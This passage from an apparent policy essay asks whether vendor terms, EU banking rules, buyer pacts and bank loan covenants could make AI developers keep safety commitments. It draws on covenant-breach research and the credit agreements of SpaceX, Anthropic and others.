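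Vendors adopted these indemnities quickly. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google had introduced some protection for AI outputs. Customers had good reason to want it, since a copyright owner could sue them directly, but they have much less reason to demand protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

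OpenAI also promises not to materially reduce its output indemnity without the customer's written agreement. A safety covenant needs the same protection against amendment, and it would be easy to draft. OpenAI could promise in similar words not to weaken its safety framework during a customer's subscription.

For most other harms, customers indemnify the vendor instead. OpenAI's and Google's customers must cover claims arising from the applications they build. If a company's customer-service chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice and the injured person sues OpenAI, OpenAI can ask the company to pay. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower and covers claims about the customer's inputs or its prohibited uses of Claude.

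### A $40 million loss under a $2 million contract

A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Suppose a retailer pays an AI vendor $2 million a year, and a faulty model costs the retailer $40 million, of which $10 million is the direct cost of repairing its systems and $30 million is lost profit. The retailer proves that the vendor broke the contract.

All three agreements normally exclude lost profits, which leaves a claim for $10 million. The cap then reduces the claim to the fees the retailer paid in the previous 12 months, or $2 million, which is 5% of its $40 million loss. If the fault occurs two months into the contract and the retailer pays monthly, the cap is about $333,000. A cap that covered the whole loss would equal 20 years of fees.

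Under OpenAI's agreement, neither limit would apply if the retailer proved gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. Proving this would probably require OpenAI's internal records. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but California law does not let a company use a contract to excuse its own fraud or wilful injury.

The retailer is even less protected if it uses an early version of a product, when the vendor may know least about the model's risks. OpenAI accepts no liability for "beta" services, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for its own beta services to the lower of $1,000 or a year's fees.

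Even with the cap, a widespread failure could cost the vendor a year's revenue if every customer recovered a full year's fees. But Anthropic and OpenAI require customers to use private arbitration and bar them from bringing class actions. Each customer would have to decide whether a claim worth at most a year's fees justified the legal costs and a dispute with a supplier it might still need.

### What a customer can find out

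An audit right lets the customer, or someone it appoints, inspect the vendor's records or premises. OpenAI offers less than this, giving the customer a copy of an independent auditor's report on its security controls. Anthropic makes such reports available through its online compliance centre, though its commercial terms do not require it to. European data protection law gives customers a way to audit a vendor that processes personal data for them, but only to check how the vendor handles that data.

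A security audit might find that too many employees can access customer files, but it would not normally check whether the vendor finished its dangerous-capability tests before releasing a model.

Customers also have little right to be told when safeguards are weakened. OpenAI must notify them when an update materially reduces the service's functionality, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. Removing a safety filter would usually make the model do more, so it would not trigger the notice. Customers may also leave if OpenAI materially weakens its *security* measures, but the five days run from the update, so a customer that learns of the change after that has lost the right. The GSA clause, by contrast, entitles federal agencies to notice of weakened guardrails.

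Google's 12-month notice before discontinuing a service protects a business that has built its software around one model. But a long notice period could be dangerous if Google discovered that the model could help people attack power grids, so Google's terms allow faster changes to address a material security risk. Any safety contract that guarantees continuity should contain a similar exception.

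The vendors have much stronger rights to monitor their customers. Google uses automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services and may log suspicious prompts for review. Anthropic can designate some models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review customers' data for safety purposes, even if it had promised a customer not to retain data. These terms may well prevent misuse, and they also show that Anthropic will insist on a safety term that somewhat reduces its customers' privacy.

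### Harm to outsiders and conduct before a sale

If a criminal uses a model to shut down the computers of a hospital that has no contract with the vendor, the hospital cannot claim under the vendor's agreement with the criminal or anyone else. OpenAI's agreement expressly excludes third-party beneficiaries, who are people outside a contract whom the law allows to enforce it. Google's does too, unless it states otherwise. The hospital could still sue for negligence, and the vendor's liability cap would not bind it, because it never agreed to the cap. But it would have to prove that the vendor owed it a duty of care and caused the damage.

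The vendor's other customers could not easily act for the hospital either. A bank that used the same model without trouble has lost nothing, so it would gain little from arbitration, though it could leave the vendor.

The three agreements also govern only the services a vendor supplies to customers, while much of a safety framework is meant to address risks that arise earlier. A developer that trained a dangerous model and used it in-house without adequate safeguards would not breach any of them merely by doing so.

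### Whether large customers get better terms

Most signed contracts are confidential, so published terms reveal little about what the largest customers obtain. World Commerce & Contracting, an association for contract managers, regularly finds in its surveys across industries that limits on liability are among the most negotiated terms, but that ranking doesn't show which side prevails or how often.

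Research on cloud computing suggests which customers might have bargaining power with AI vendors. Hon, Millard and Walden interviewed cloud providers, customers and lawyers for *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012) and found that large customers, such as banks and governments, could negotiate changes that smaller ones could not. The interviews predate today's AI vendors, and there were too few interviewees to establish how often customers succeed. AI vendors may also be harder to bargain with when only a few companies offer the best models.

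Some differences between customers' terms are public. The version of Anthropic's terms that the reseller Carahsoft offers to US government customers attaches the service-specific terms in force when an order starts, while ordinary customers get a version that Anthropic can update on 30 days' notice. OpenAI gives similar protection to any business that signs an individual order form, since later changes to its agreement generally do not apply to that order. Both vendors can therefore manage several versions of their terms at once, as they would have to if a customer tied them to a dated version of a safety framework.

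None of these concessions concerns how the vendor develops AI. A customer has limited bargaining power and will probably use it to negotiate price, reliability and a higher cap before asking for promises that mainly protect third parties.

### What European banks must obtain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It requires every contract they sign for technology services to cover matters such as service levels, data protection, help during incidents and termination rights. Its definition of technology services is broad enough to include access to an AI model.

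The requirements are stricter when the service supports a "critical or important" function. An AI model that processes payments would probably qualify, but one that summarises staff meetings probably would not. For a critical service, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier. It must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere. The bank must be able to terminate the contract if the supplier seriously breaches it or the law, or has proven weaknesses in how it manages technology risks.

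The standard AI terms fall well short of this. They provide a yearly copy of an audit report but no right to inspect, and Anthropic and Google can ordinarily end their agreements on 30 days' notice, which is very little time to replace a payment system. A bank that wants to use these vendors for a critical function needs an addendum.

This legal duty strengthens the bank's position in negotiations. Without it, a vendor can offer a discount for dropping the audit clause, or refuse the clause and bet that the bank wants the model too much to walk away. Under DORA, the bank cannot lawfully go without the clause for a critical service. Its competitors need the same clause, so a vendor that refuses gives up critical work across the European financial sector. Granting the clause is also cheaper, because one addendum can serve thousands of customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer special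 contract terms to regulated financial companies.

Other laws have changed standard terms in much the same way. Google Cloud revised several clauses in November 2023 to comply with Australia's law on unfair contract terms, according to its log of contract changes. It added terms for the EU Data Act on 9 September 2025, three days before that law began to apply, and customers did not have to bargain for either change.

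There is much less evidence that banks use their new rights against AI vendors. A bank has little reason to announce that it has audited a supplier, and even less to reveal that it found something wrong. Early signs suggest many firms were still working out what they had bought. European supervisors ran a trial in 2024 of the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires, and only 6.5% of nearly 1,000 registers passed every data-quality check.

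DORA is meant to keep banks running, and its audit rights serve that purpose. A bank could reasonably ask whether an AI agent might leak account data or make unauthorised payments, but it would struggle to justify inspecting a developer's tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. If the bank buys Claude through Amazon's cloud platform, its contract and audit rights may apply mainly to Amazon, which did not train the model. To make DORA a tool for AI safety, legislators would have to require banks to check how a model was tested before release, and require developers further up the supply chain to cooperate.

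### Buyers acting together

Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group in 2017 with other European financial firms. Its members audit Amazon, Google and Microsoft together, so each supplier can deal with one team instead of dozens. DORA allows such pooled audits. The group concentrates on security and resilience, but it shows that competitors can share the cost of checking a supplier.

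In December 2021 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies including Walmart, Meta, Nike and CVS Health, published 55 questions to ask vendors of hiring software about bias in their algorithms. Employers had a direct interest in the answers because they could face discrimination claims. The questions helped buyers choose among vendors, but a vendor did not take on a duty to anyone by answering them.

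The clothing industry went much further after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. More than 200 brands signed a legally binding accord with trade unions. They agreed to have their suppliers' factories inspected and to stop buying from those that refused repairs. The unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises, and did so twice. One of the brands settled for $2.3 million in 2018.

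AI customers could copy that structure by promising an independent safety organisation not to buy any model released before an agreed evaluator has reported on it. The organisation could enforce the promise against a customer tempted by a new model, which addresses the buyer's main weakness as an enforcer. The developer would not have to sign anything, but it would know that it would lose sales by releasing a model early.

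Such a pact would be harder to sustain than the clothing accord. The brands bought from many factories that needed their orders, whereas AI customers choose among a handful of leading developers. A company that waits for an evaluator may also fall behind a competitor that does not. The members would need advice on competition law, because they would be agreeing not to buy from certain suppliers. The clothing brands acted after a disaster killed workers who made their products, and most AI customers have not yet had a comparable reason to accept such restrictions.

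## Bank loans: what lenders do when a covenant is broken

AI contracts are too new, and too often secret, to show how counterparties usually respond to a breach. Bank loans have a much longer record. American companies have broken thousands of loan covenants since the 1990s, and listed companies must disclose some of those breaches, so economists can compare what happened before and after a breach.

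Researchers have found that lenders seldom demand repayment when a borrower breaks a covenant. Lenders usually waive the breach, and often want something in return, such as a fee, more interest or a say in how the company spends its money.

### How a financial covenant works

A borrower typically makes many promises in a loan agreement, which might include delivering its accounts on time, insuring its buildings and paying no large dividends. It usually also agrees to keep some financial measure, such as its debt relative to its earnings, within a limit. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, found at least one of these financial covenants in almost 97% of 3,603 loan agreements.

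Most financial covenants in bank loans are **maintenance covenants**, which the borrower must satisfy regularly, typically every quarter. Bonds more often have **incurrence covenants**, which apply only when the borrower does something specific, such as issuing new debt. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, consider bank loans much more restrictive for this reason. A company can break a maintenance covenant simply because its customers buy less.

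A ban on releasing a model before an evaluator reports resembles an incurrence covenant, because the developer can always comply by waiting. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft would be closer to a maintenance covenant.

The usual explanation for giving a lender power over a company that has made every payment comes from *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992). In the paper's model, an entrepreneur with no money needs a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also gets other satisfactions from the project, so they will sometimes disagree about what the company should do. Their contract can't specify the right decision for every situation, because nobody can foresee every situation or describe each one clearly enough for a court to check whether it had happened. They therefore agree in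 advance who will decide.

Bolton (2014) explains in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* that under a debt contract, the entrepreneur stays in control while the company does well, and the financier gains control if it defaults. A financial covenant gives the lender power earlier, when the company's results worsen, often long before it misses a payment.

The lender does not have to use that power. *The Loan Covenant Channel* (Chodorow-Reich and Falato, 2020) describes a credit line that a group of banks led by HSBC gave Lifetime Brands in 2006. The whole debt would fall due automatically if Lifetime filed for bankruptcy, but if it broke a covenant, the debt would fall due only if enough of the banks demanded it. Lifetime broke a covenant in December 2008. Three months later it signed an amended agreement with different covenants and a lower borrowing limit.

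### A breach in numbers

Suppose a company owes a bank $360 million and must keep its debt at or below 4.0 times its annual earnings. It earns $100 million, so its ratio is 3.6. Then its earnings fall to $80 million and the ratio rises to 4.5. To comply, the company would have to cut its debt to $320 million by repaying $40 million, or half a year's earnings.

The bank may now demand the full $360 million. The company almost certainly doesn't have it, and a forced sale of its assets might raise less than it owes. The bank instead waives the breach in return for a fee of 0.25% of the loan ($0.9 million), an extra 0.5% in interest ($1.8 million a year) and a limit on how much the company invests.

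The company pays $2.7 million in the first year, which is far cheaper than bankruptcy. The bank earns more, and the investment limit leaves more cash for repaying the loan. But if earnings are still $80 million next quarter, the company will need another waiver or a renegotiated covenant limit of perhaps 5.0.

Real waivers can be harsher. Digital Generation Systems broke a covenant on its debt ratio in September 2005 and got a waiver in November, according to Nini and colleagues. In return, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, halved its permitted capital spending (on things like buildings and equipment) and tightened the limits on dividends. The company had very strong cash flows the following year.

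### How often lenders demand something

Roberts and Sufi read the public filings of 500 randomly chosen companies that had recently broken a financial covenant. They followed each company for two quarters after the breach.

| What the company reported | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|
| The lender waived the breach, with no other response reported | 63% |
| The lender responded in at least one of the three ways below | 32% |
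| Reduced the size of the loan or credit line | 24% |
| Raised the interest rate | 15% |
| Required more collateral | 7% |
| The company ended the loan itself | 4% |

The lender ended the loan in only four of the 500 cases, and each time it first imposed worse terms, then asked the company to find another lender. The 63% figure probably overstates how many waivers lenders granted without getting anything in return, because companies did not have to disclose what they had given.

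The lenders were gentler with borrowers that had alternatives. A company with plenty of cash, little debt or a credit rating was less likely to report a cut in its credit, a higher interest rate or a demand for collateral. This is discouraging for safety covenants because the leading AI developers have many willing investors and suppliers.

Public filings also miss many breaches, because a company need not report one that its lender waives before the reporting period ends. Nini and colleagues (2012) found that between 10% and 20% of listed American companies reported a breach in any given year from 1996 to 2008. Chodorow-Reich and Falato used confidential data that bank supervisors collect on loans of at least $20 million shared by three or more institutions. A covenant was breached on about a quarter of those loans in each of the two years before the 2008 financial crisis, and on about a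 third in each crisis year. In roughly two-thirds of these cases, lenders waived the breach or reset the covenant within the year.

### What changes at the company

Companies that break covenants are usually in some trouble, so they might have cut their spending even without the breach. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, tried to separate the effect of the breach from the effect of the trouble. They studied loans from 1994 to 2005 that required either a minimum net worth (1,100 companies) or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts (499 companies).

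Chava and Roberts used a method called regression discontinuity, which relies on the exact threshold that a covenant sets. If a company must keep its net worth above $1 billion, there is little difference between having $1.05 billion and $0.95 billion, except that in the second case the lender can demand repayment. A sudden drop in investment at the threshold is therefore probably due to the lender's new power. They found that capital spending fell by about 1% of the company's capital per quarter, a 13% drop from its earlier level. The result was nearly the same when they looked only at companies close to the threshold.

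How far investment fell after a company broke a covenant depended heavily on its relationship with the lender. Investment dropped by 1.7% of capital at companies that had never dealt with their lender before, but by only 0.2% at those with a long-time lender. It dropped by 2.3% when there was a single lender and by 0.3% when a large group of banks had made the loan. Chava and Roberts think lenders intervene most where they have most reason to distrust the managers. A developer's oldest and friendliest backer might therefore be the most lenient about enforcing a safety covenant.

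Lenders also influence who runs the company. Nini and colleagues examined 8,945 companies between 1997 and 2008, and had data on chief executives for the larger ones. About 1.5% of these larger companies forced out their chief executive in a typical quarter before a breach, compared with nearly 4% in the quarter after it. A lender that directly manages a borrower risks being sued by the shareholders, so lenders are more likely to hint that a new executive would make the next waiver easier to get. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* (Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano, 2014) found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after a breach, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors.

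### Enforcement for the lender's benefit

Lenders rarely demand repayment when a covenant is broken, but they enforce covenants in other ways. In the worked example, the bank never makes the company bring its ratio back to 4.0, but the company still pays for the breach and loses some of its freedom. The right to demand $360 million is valuable to the bank mainly because the company will give up a good deal to stop the bank from using it. Covenants probably also affect companies that never break them, since managers may cut spending to stay within a limit, but studies of breaches don't capture that effect.

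The lender chooses its demands to protect its own money. A fee and a higher rate pay it for taking more risk, collateral gives it something to sell, and a smaller credit line reduces what it can lose.

Shareholders may benefit too. Nini and colleagues found that the operating cash flow of companies that broke a covenant fell for five quarters before the breach and recovered afterwards. After the breach, the companies' shares returned about 5% a year more than risk-adjusted benchmarks. Nini and colleagues conclude that lenders' actions raise the value of the average company that breaks a covenant. But shareholders and lenders both want the company to make money, so it is not surprising that a lender's intervention sometimes helps both.

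During the financial crisis, a lender's own health affected how it responded to a breach. Chodorow-Reich and Falato ranked 34 lenders by their exposure to the crisis, using their ties to the failed bank Lehman Brothers, their exposure to mortgage securities and their trading results. After a breach, borrowers from the weakest lenders were over 20 percentage points more likely to have their loans reduced than borrowers from the healthiest ones. The weak lenders did not cut long-term loans to companies that had kept their covenants. In 2006 and 2007, before the crisis, they had treated breaches much as other lenders did.

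Chodorow-Reich and Falato acknowledge that they can't completely rule out other explanations, because companies do not choose lenders at random. Still, the most likely explanation is that banks short of money used the breaches to get out of loans they could no longer afford. A lender could use a safety covenant the same way. In a bad year, it might cut off a developer over a late report, even if it had overlooked an untested model when its finances were stronger.

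### Renegotiation without a breach

Most changes to loans are unrelated to a breach. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements that listed American companies signed between 1996 and 2005. Among loans of more than a year whose outcome they could observe, the parties renegotiated over 90% before the loan was due. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were connected to a breach or a missed payment. More often, the borrower's prospects had changed, or credit had become cheaper or more expensive elsewhere.

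On average, these changes moved the interest rate by 0.64 percentage points, the amount by $193 million and the length of the loan by 2.1 years, whether up or down. Roberts and Sufi counted only the first renegotiation of each loan, and left out any that changed only the covenants. A later study, *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* (Roberts, 2011), found that the typical bank loan was renegotiated five times, or once every nine months.

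Studies that look specifically at covenants disagree about whether changes usually loosen or tighten them. Denis and Wang (2014), in *Debt covenant renegotiations and creditor control rights*, examined renegotiations from 1996 to 2011 and found that the parties often changed covenants when the borrower had broken none, and mostly loosened them, by large amounts. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, found that 28.9% of loan contracts in a random sample of American companies had a financial covenant amended at least once. Of those amendments, 42.6% came when the borrower had broken no covenant, but the amendments were more likely to tighten the covenants than to loosen them.

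The two studies' results probably differ because Luneva separates lasting amendments from short-term relief, such as a higher limit for a single month. Luneva notes that earlier research, including Denis and Wang's, combined the two. Temporary relief nearly always loosens a covenant, so a count that includes it will show more loosening.

In either case, the written covenant is a poor guide to what the borrower will have to do two years later. Roberts argues that borrowers accept strict terms because they expect to be able to renegotiate them. An AI developer might sign a demanding safety covenant for the same reason. Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI clause from their agreement without any reported breach, and removing a term that way would be ordinary in lending.

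Frequent renegotiation is sensible in a loan because a financial ratio is only a rough sign of whether the lender should step in. Luneva fitted a mathematical model of these decisions to the data and estimated that covenants that never gave the lender control by mistake would still fail to give it control in about 31% of the cases where it should have it. For an average company, Luneva estimates that the expected loss from leaving the wrong side in control is about $136 million and that an amendment costs about $4 million, so it is often worth changing a covenant as soon as new information arrives.

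### Whether a safety covenant would work the same way

A financial ratio is easier to check than most safety measures. Borrowers calculate it from accounts that follow published rules, and auditors examine the annual accounts. The chief financial officer must regularly send the lender a detailed report on the company's compliance. Even so, lenders rarely rely on the ordinary meaning of a term. Chava and Roberts restricted their study to two kinds of covenant partly because each loan agreement has its own definition of even a simple word like "debt".

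A safety covenant would need at least as much detail, but its drafters would have much less precedent to work from. If experienced lenders' covenants still miss nearly a third of the cases that matter, a covenant based on capability tests as ambiguous as Anthropic's would presumably miss more.

The lender's incentives are a harder problem. When a company's debt rises from 3.6 to 4.5 times its earnings, the bank is more likely to lose money, so it has a reason to act. Suppose the same bank has lent $360 million to an AI developer that earns $100 million a year, and the loan agreement bars the developer from releasing a model before an evaluator reports. If the developer releases one early and its earnings rise to $120 million, its debt falls from 3.6 to 3.0 times its earnings, so the breach has made the loan safer by the bank's usual measure.

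The bank might still worry that the untested model will cause a disaster. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that bankrupts the developer and leaves the bank with nothing, which makes the bank's expected loss $3.6 million. If the bank charges the same fee and extra interest as before, it will collect that amount in 18 months ($0.9 million from the fee and $2.7 million from the extra interest). The bank would then be fully compensated for its risk, but the model would still be on the market and the people it endangered would have received nothing.

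The charge would not deter the developer much either. The developer would pay $2.7 million in the first year for a release that brought in an extra $20 million. The bank could try to charge more, but most bank loans have no penalty for early repayment, so a developer with other offers could borrow elsewhere and repay the bank.

A breach of an ordinary financial covenant could make a developer less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* used US Census Bureau data to show that, after breaking covenants, companies mostly cut jobs and investment at their less productive sites and in businesses outside their main line. A lender looking for savings at an AI company might target its safety research team for similar cuts, since the team brings in no revenue. But a limit on capital spending would restrict purchases of chips and data centres, which could slow the development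 of more powerful models.

Lenders' methods are more promising than their motives. Lenders told Chava and Roberts that after a breach they might ask for compliance reports monthly or even weekly, instead of quarterly. A counterparty that cared about safety could respond to a late evaluation by asking for monthly test results, or a pause in the next training run until the evaluator caught up. But it would need to understand what it was asking for. In the census study, the changes were concentrated at companies whose main lenders had experience in the industry, and few banks have experience testing AI models.

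Lenders also set financial covenants tightly, so that a breach gives them an early warning. The typical company that broke one still had positive cash flow, and only about 7% of violators failed or otherwise disappeared within a year because of financial distress. A safety covenant could give a similar warning if it covered the steps before a release, such as giving the evaluator access to the model by a certain date. The developer would then be in breach while there was still time to delay the release. If the covenant covered only the release, the warning might come too late, especially if the developer had published the model's weights.

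A loan agreement could also help outsiders learn of a breach. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose covenant breaches that remain unresolved at the date of their accounts. If these rules covered a safety covenant in a loan, investors and the public might learn that a listed developer had skipped an evaluation. The developer could still avoid disclosing the breach by getting a waiver before the quarter ended.

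In a shared loan, the parties could make such waivers harder to get by requiring every lender to agree to them. Roberts and Sufi report that a simple majority of the lenders can usually waive a breach, but that changes to the interest rate, repayment schedule or collateral often require every lender's agreement. If the same rule covered the safety covenant, any one lender could block a waiver, including a foundation or public body with little interest in the fee.

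## Loans with few covenants, and what AI companies' lenders ask for

A lender can charge for waiving a covenant only if the loan has one. Over the past two decades, many riskier borrowers have persuaded lenders to make covenant-lite loans, which leave out the financial tests the borrowers would otherwise face every quarter.

A covenant-lite loan drops maintenance covenants but keeps incurrence covenants, such as a limit on new borrowing. As *High Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Ivashina, 2022) explains, a borrower that crosses the limit in a maintenance covenant may have to hand control to its lenders, while one that crosses the limit in an incurrence covenant only loses the freedom to do certain things.

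Take again a company that owes $360 million, earns $100 million a year and has a debt limit of 4.0 times its earnings.

| What happens | Test every quarter | Test on new borrowing only |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings fall to $80 million, so the ratio rises to 4.5 | Breach, and the lender may demand repayment | No breach |
| The company then wants to borrow another $40 million | It needs the lender's consent | It needs the lender's consent |
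| Earnings recover to $100 million and it wants to borrow $30 million, for a ratio of 3.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the first row differs, but it covers the period when the lender most wants a say. Under the covenant-lite loan, the lender may be unable to intervene in a declining company until it misses a payment.

Lenders have at least kept incurrence covenants, the kind that a ban on early release resembles.

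### How far lenders have loosened their terms

In 2015, 70% of new leveraged loans (loans to companies with heavy debts or weak credit) were covenant-lite, nearly three times the previous peak in 2007, according to *Covenant-Light Contracts and Creditor Coordination* (Becker and Ivashina, 2016). The share had passed 80% by the early 2020s.

*Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) found that the proportion of listed American companies reporting a broken financial covenant fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019. Companies may have become healthier, or lenders may have set easier tests.

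Griffin and colleagues modeled how lenders decide how tight to make a covenant. A tighter covenant catches more borrowers heading for trouble, but more healthy borrowers break it too. The researchers attribute the decline in covenant violations mainly to lenders' growing willingness to give up early warnings in return for fewer false alarms.

That effect can be large. Suppose 10 of a bank's 100 borrowers are heading for trouble. Under a tight covenant, nine of them breach, and so do 20 healthy companies, for a total of 29 breaches. Under a loose covenant, five of the troubled borrowers and three healthy companies breach, for a total of eight. The loose covenant produces 72% fewer breaches, even though the borrowers are no healthier.

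Looser terms are therefore the immediate cause of the decline, but Griffin and colleagues think lenders loosened them mostly because the mix of listed companies changed. In their 2019 draft, *Losing Control*, they had said that the mix of companies could not explain the trend and that covenants had loosened for all types of borrower. The decline is well established, but this reversal is a reason to be cautious about its cause.

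A lender setting a safety covenant would face the same trade-off, but would have less reason to put up with false alarms. The lender loses money if a loose financial covenant fails to catch a failing company, while most of the loss from a dangerous model that a loose safety covenant fails to catch would fall on other people.

### Why lenders accepted fewer tests

One explanation for loans with few covenants is that investors wanted more loans than were available. *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates* (Berlin, Nini and Yu, 2018) quotes Jerome Powell, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, who said in February 2015 that demand for higher-yielding assets had been very strong and loan terms "highly favorable to borrowers".

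Ivashina and Vallée (2019) examined 1,240 credit agreements and found weaker terms where non-bank investors supplied more of the money. Lenders got only modestly higher interest in return. Ivashina and Vallée think sophisticated borrowers exploited investors' search for yield by hiding weak terms in complicated contracts. Many agreements contained covenants that forbade something, but clauses that weakened those covenants were also widespread. A lender could similarly negotiate a ban on releasing AI models early and get little protection from it if the contract exempted "previews" and "minor updates".

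Becker and Ivashina consider a different explanation, the difficulty of getting many lenders to agree. Mutual funds and other non-bank investors bought a growing share of leveraged loans after the financial crisis. They are more numerous than the banks in a traditional loan, have narrower skills and often want different things. If a healthy company breaks a covenant by accident, a few banks can waive the breach quickly, while a hundred funds might take weeks. Borrowers and lenders may therefore both prefer a loan with fewer covenants to renegotiate.

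Requiring every lender's consent to waive a safety covenant would make waivers harder to get, but a developer that foresaw this difficulty would be less likely to sign the covenant.

Berlin and colleagues argue that lenders have given up less control than the figures suggest. A company often has both a term loan, paid out as a lump sum, and a revolving credit line, which it can draw on and repay as it likes. In a later version of *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates* (2019), they found that even when the term loan is covenant-lite, the credit line almost always keeps its financial covenants. Only the credit line's lenders can monitor and renegotiate those covenants. This keeps some discipline on the borrower without requiring the term loan's many investors to agree on anything.

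These explanations are compatible, since investors' appetite could have weakened the terms while the difficulty of coordination determined which lenders kept the remaining tests. But the 2019 draft of *Losing Control* found that neither an increased supply of credit nor the rise of institutional lenders explained the fall in breaches. If credit lines kept their covenants while breaches fell by 70%, many of those covenants had probably become easier to satisfy.

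A safety covenant could copy the split by giving one lender with technical expertise the sole right to monitor and waive it. The covenant would then depend on that lender's willingness to enforce it, because the others could not.

### What happens when the borrower fails

It is less clear how much looser covenants cost lenders after a default. PitchBook's *Leveraged Loans* (2026) reported in October that distressed loans had reached a six-year high, which pointed to more defaults and lower recoveries. But a weak economy or a troubled industry can also lower recoveries, so the figure does not isolate the effect of looser covenants.

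Jang (2025) provides better evidence in *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency*, which uses hand-collected bankruptcy and securities filings to study what banks do as a borrower nears bankruptcy. Most companies' banks moved towards narrower covenants rather than stricter monitoring. These included "springing" covenants, which apply only under certain conditions. Banks were more likely to loosen their monitoring when the company's assets would cover their loans in full. Junior creditors, whom the company repays after the banks, then recovered less.

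A lender that is sure of being repaid may therefore stop monitoring the borrower, which can hurt other people. Junior creditors at least have a claim on the company and some warning that they rank behind the bank, but people harmed by an AI model would have no rights under the loan.

### SpaceX's bank loans

SpaceX owns xAI, so its loans show what banks ask of a company that develops frontier models. SpaceX's *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026), signed on 2 March, provides $20 billion from banks including Bank of America, Citibank and JPMorgan. A bridge loan is temporary finance that a company expects to replace. SpaceX used this one to repay $17.5 billion of expensive debt from X and xAI, which roughly halved the yearly interest cost to about $900 million, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*.

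The loan is not covenant-lite, because it limits SpaceX's leverage ratio, broadly its debt relative to its earnings, to 3.75 at the end of every quarter. The limit can rise once, to 4.25, for four quarters after a qualifying acquisition. SpaceX must send its lenders quarterly accounts, with a certificate showing that it has met the limit.

The banks also wrote in protections for the assets they cared about. With some exceptions, SpaceX may not sell or spin off Starlink, its satellite internet business, or license Starlink's most important technology to outsiders. A section on environmental compliance covers hazardous materials, presumably because pollution claims can be expensive for a borrower. None of the agreement's section headings mentions AI safety or a safety framework.

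A safety law could still matter because SpaceX represents that it obeys all applicable law. The representation excludes violations that could not reasonably be expected to have a "Material Adverse Effect", which in loan agreements roughly means serious damage to the business or its ability to repay. If xAI broke California's SB 53, the representation would probably remain true, because the fine alone, at up to $1 million per violation, would hardly threaten a company that can borrow $20 billion.

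Some limits loosen automatically as SpaceX grows financially stronger. Before a share sale that meets the agreement's conditions, SpaceX can take on up to $1 billion of certain additional debts. Afterwards, the limit is 7.5% of its total assets. SpaceX's subsidiaries may also borrow up to $11.75 billion against GPUs, as long as those lenders have no general claim on the parent company.

On the day SpaceX signed the bridge loan, the lenders on an older credit line excused three breaches. SpaceX's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver* (2026) records that the company had taken on debt and pledged assets in ways the agreement did not allow, and had failed to make some subsidiaries guarantee its debts. The breaches may have resulted from SpaceX's recent acquisition of xAI and its debts, but the document does not give a cause.

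The lenders asked SpaceX to pay their expenses and give up any legal claims against them over the loan. They made the waiver conditional on the new bridge loan taking effect. Bank of America and Citibank were lenders on both loans, so they were forgiving a borrower to which they were about to lend much more. If the older agreement had contained a safety covenant, they would have had the same reason to excuse a breach of it.

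### Anthropic, OpenAI and the data centres

Anthropic obtained a $2.5 billion credit line in May 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Billions of Dollars in New Credit Amid IPO Preparations*, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called the banks' backing a testament to the strength of the business and "the resonance of our mission". Supporting a mission does not by itself give banks a right to enforce it. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s IPO is now expected to begin marketing in mid-October* reported that Anthropic was finalising a $15 billion credit line before its share sale. Rijo lists a credit agreement among the contracts Anthropic filed in October.

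Credit lines usually have a financial covenant, but a strong borrower can avoid one. The chip maker AMD agreed a credit line in 2026 with no financial covenants. AMD pays between 0.03% and 0.05% a year on undrawn money, or at most $500,000 for every $1 billion. Anthropic's bargaining position is also strong. The company still had most of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz, so it may never need to draw on a $15 billion line. A covenant that applied only once Anthropic had drawn a set share of the line might therefore never take effect.

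Broadcom's notes give Anthropic even more room. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash. At 9%, a $10 billion debt would grow to about $10.9 billion after a year. A lender normally learns that a borrower is in trouble when the borrower misses an interest payment, but Broadcom would not get that warning.

OpenAI has also filed for a share sale, but confidentially. PYMNTS expects the sale in 2027. Until OpenAI makes its filing public, outsiders won't see the kind of exhibits that revealed SpaceX's loan terms.

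Companies that build data centres or rent out chips do much of the borrowing for AI, and their lenders worry about whether the AI developers will keep paying. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, closed a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the loan lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal yearly amounts, it would still owe just over $1 billion when a typical contract ended, and it would need new customers for three-year-old chips.

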